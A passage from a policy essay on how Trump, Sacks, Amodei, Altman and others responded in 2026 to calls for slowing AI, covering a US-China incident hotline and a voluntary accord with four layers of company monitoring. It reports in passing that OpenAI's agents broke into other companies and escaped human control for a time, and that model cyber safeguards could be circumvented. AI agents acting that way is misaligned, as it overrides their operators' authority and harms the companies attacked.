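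Nvidia's Jensen Huang was the clearest opponent among leading industry figures, and dismissed the risks as overblown. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, so a slowdown could cost it a great deal. That does not show that Huang is wrong, any more than Anthropic's interest in chip controls shows that Amodei is.

### Trump and Sacks

Trump rejected the slowdown within days. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to preserve the American lead over China. On 14 September he phoned in to a conference where Huang was speaking and called the companies' concerns "a hoax". He also wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

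Garekar quotes Trump's reason for distrusting the companies. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The question is reasonable if he means that people should look for hidden motives. But if he takes a request for regulation as a sign of bad faith, and would take silence as a sign that there was no danger, then nothing the companies say could persuade him.

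His government nevertheless restricted two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks in June because it feared that people could get around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. The administration therefore seems willing to restrict a model when it sees a specific security threat. It has not said how serious the threat must be, and a threat from one model may not persuade it to limit the development of others.

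Sacks, unlike Trump, came close to stating a condition. He wrote that if the companies' unreleased models were "scary enough", he would support their decision to slow down, but that they should stop pretending to need anyone's permission. By this standard he should approve of Anthropic's delay in November. But he leaves the judgment entirely to the developer, so his condition could never lead him to support a rule that binds a company against its will.

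Sacks also argued that fear of lawsuits already gives companies a selfish reason to slow down, since they face huge liabilities if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. That incentive is real, but as Dean Ball has pointed out, a company has little reason to worry about damages far beyond what it could pay. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says he wants both regulation and liability because neither is enough alone.

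### The hotline and the accord

While Trump was dismissing the danger, his officials were negotiating with China about it. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US also reportedly wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents. Xi Jinping visited the White House later that week, and the two governments announced the incident channel on 26 September.

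Amodei's essay probably did not start these talks, because a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television had set terms for an AI dialogue on 30 August, two weeks before the essay appeared. The July break-ins are a more plausible influence, but the governments may also have wanted an easy success for the summit.

Beijing had consistently wanted to reopen chip export controls, but the American negotiators kept them out of the discussion. China accepted the channel anyway, so it does not require an end to technology barriers for every kind of cooperation, though it may still require this for a binding limit on AI.

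On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for that company, alongside Amodei, Musk, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Mascellino describes four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes problems.
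3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the response.

The accord is voluntary and contains no condition for slowing or stopping. If an auditor found that a company's controls had failed, the company itself would decide what to do. The signers said it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but did not say when.

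Amodei called the accord "a start". Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, but Basu thought he was treating the job as finished. In his November essay, Amodei said that the accord had advocated steps similar to his plan for embedded evaluators. The similarity may be limited, because an auditor who reviews a company's controls could see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access.

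Three days later, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Trump again took a mixed position in Shenzhen in November, when he opposed global regulation but reached an understanding with Xi on military AI. His words and actions are more consistent if he objects to limits on AI development but accepts cooperation that leaves companies free to continue. The events of 2026 may have made that cooperation easier, but they do not seem to have weakened his objection to limits.

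### Whether anyone else reversed

No prominent accelerationist appears to have changed sides. Yann LeCun said the break-ins did not concern him. JD Vance became suspicious of the companies that asked for a slowdown. Senator Elissa Slotkin may be an exception among politicians concerned with national security. She wants both a pause and tighter controls on chips for China, but she does not seem to have campaigned against a pause before, so her call for one in December may have been a new position rather than a reversal.

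Amodei is the closest example of a competition hawk who changed his mind. He changed his position on slowing AI but not on China. He still wants democracies to stay ahead, and Anthropic's paper *2028* had argued that they must lead in AI.

Prominent treaty advocates did not soften their positions either. Yudkowsky and Soares saw the year's incidents as support for their book, and Sanders went from proposing a moratorium on data centers to proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence. This is understandable, since most of the year's news was bad by their standards, but some of it should have made them slightly more hopeful. OpenAI's agents did not permanently escape human control, and several competing companies asked for slower progress before any law required it. An advocate who had thought competitors would never ask for this should now consider a voluntary slowdown somewhat more likely,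 even if they doubt it would last long enough.

The table compares the main responses with what each person or company had said before.

| Speaker | Earlier condition | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Expected the United States and China to continue without very strong evidence of danger | Faster AI research and the break-ins | Asked for slower development, then backed a verifiable freeze that includes China |
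| Anthropic | Would pause alone if safeguards fell behind, until it withdrew the promise in February 2026 | Its threshold for AI-accelerated research, reached in November | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks |
| Altman | Wanted an international agency for AI that could escape and improve itself | OpenAI's agents broke into other companies | Endorsed slowing and postponed OpenAI's share sale |
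| Musk | No clear condition, but signed the 2023 pause letter | The break-ins and Amodei's essay | Indicated agreement with slowing |
| Trump | None | The same events, and the summit with Xi | Rejected a slowdown but accepted the hotline and a voluntary accord |
| Sacks | Companies may slow down if their own models frighten them | The same events | Opposed new rules and welcomed the accord |
| LeCun | Wants a working design for superintelligence before regulation | The break-ins | No change |
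| Yudkowsky | Would need much better alignment methods | The break-ins | No change |
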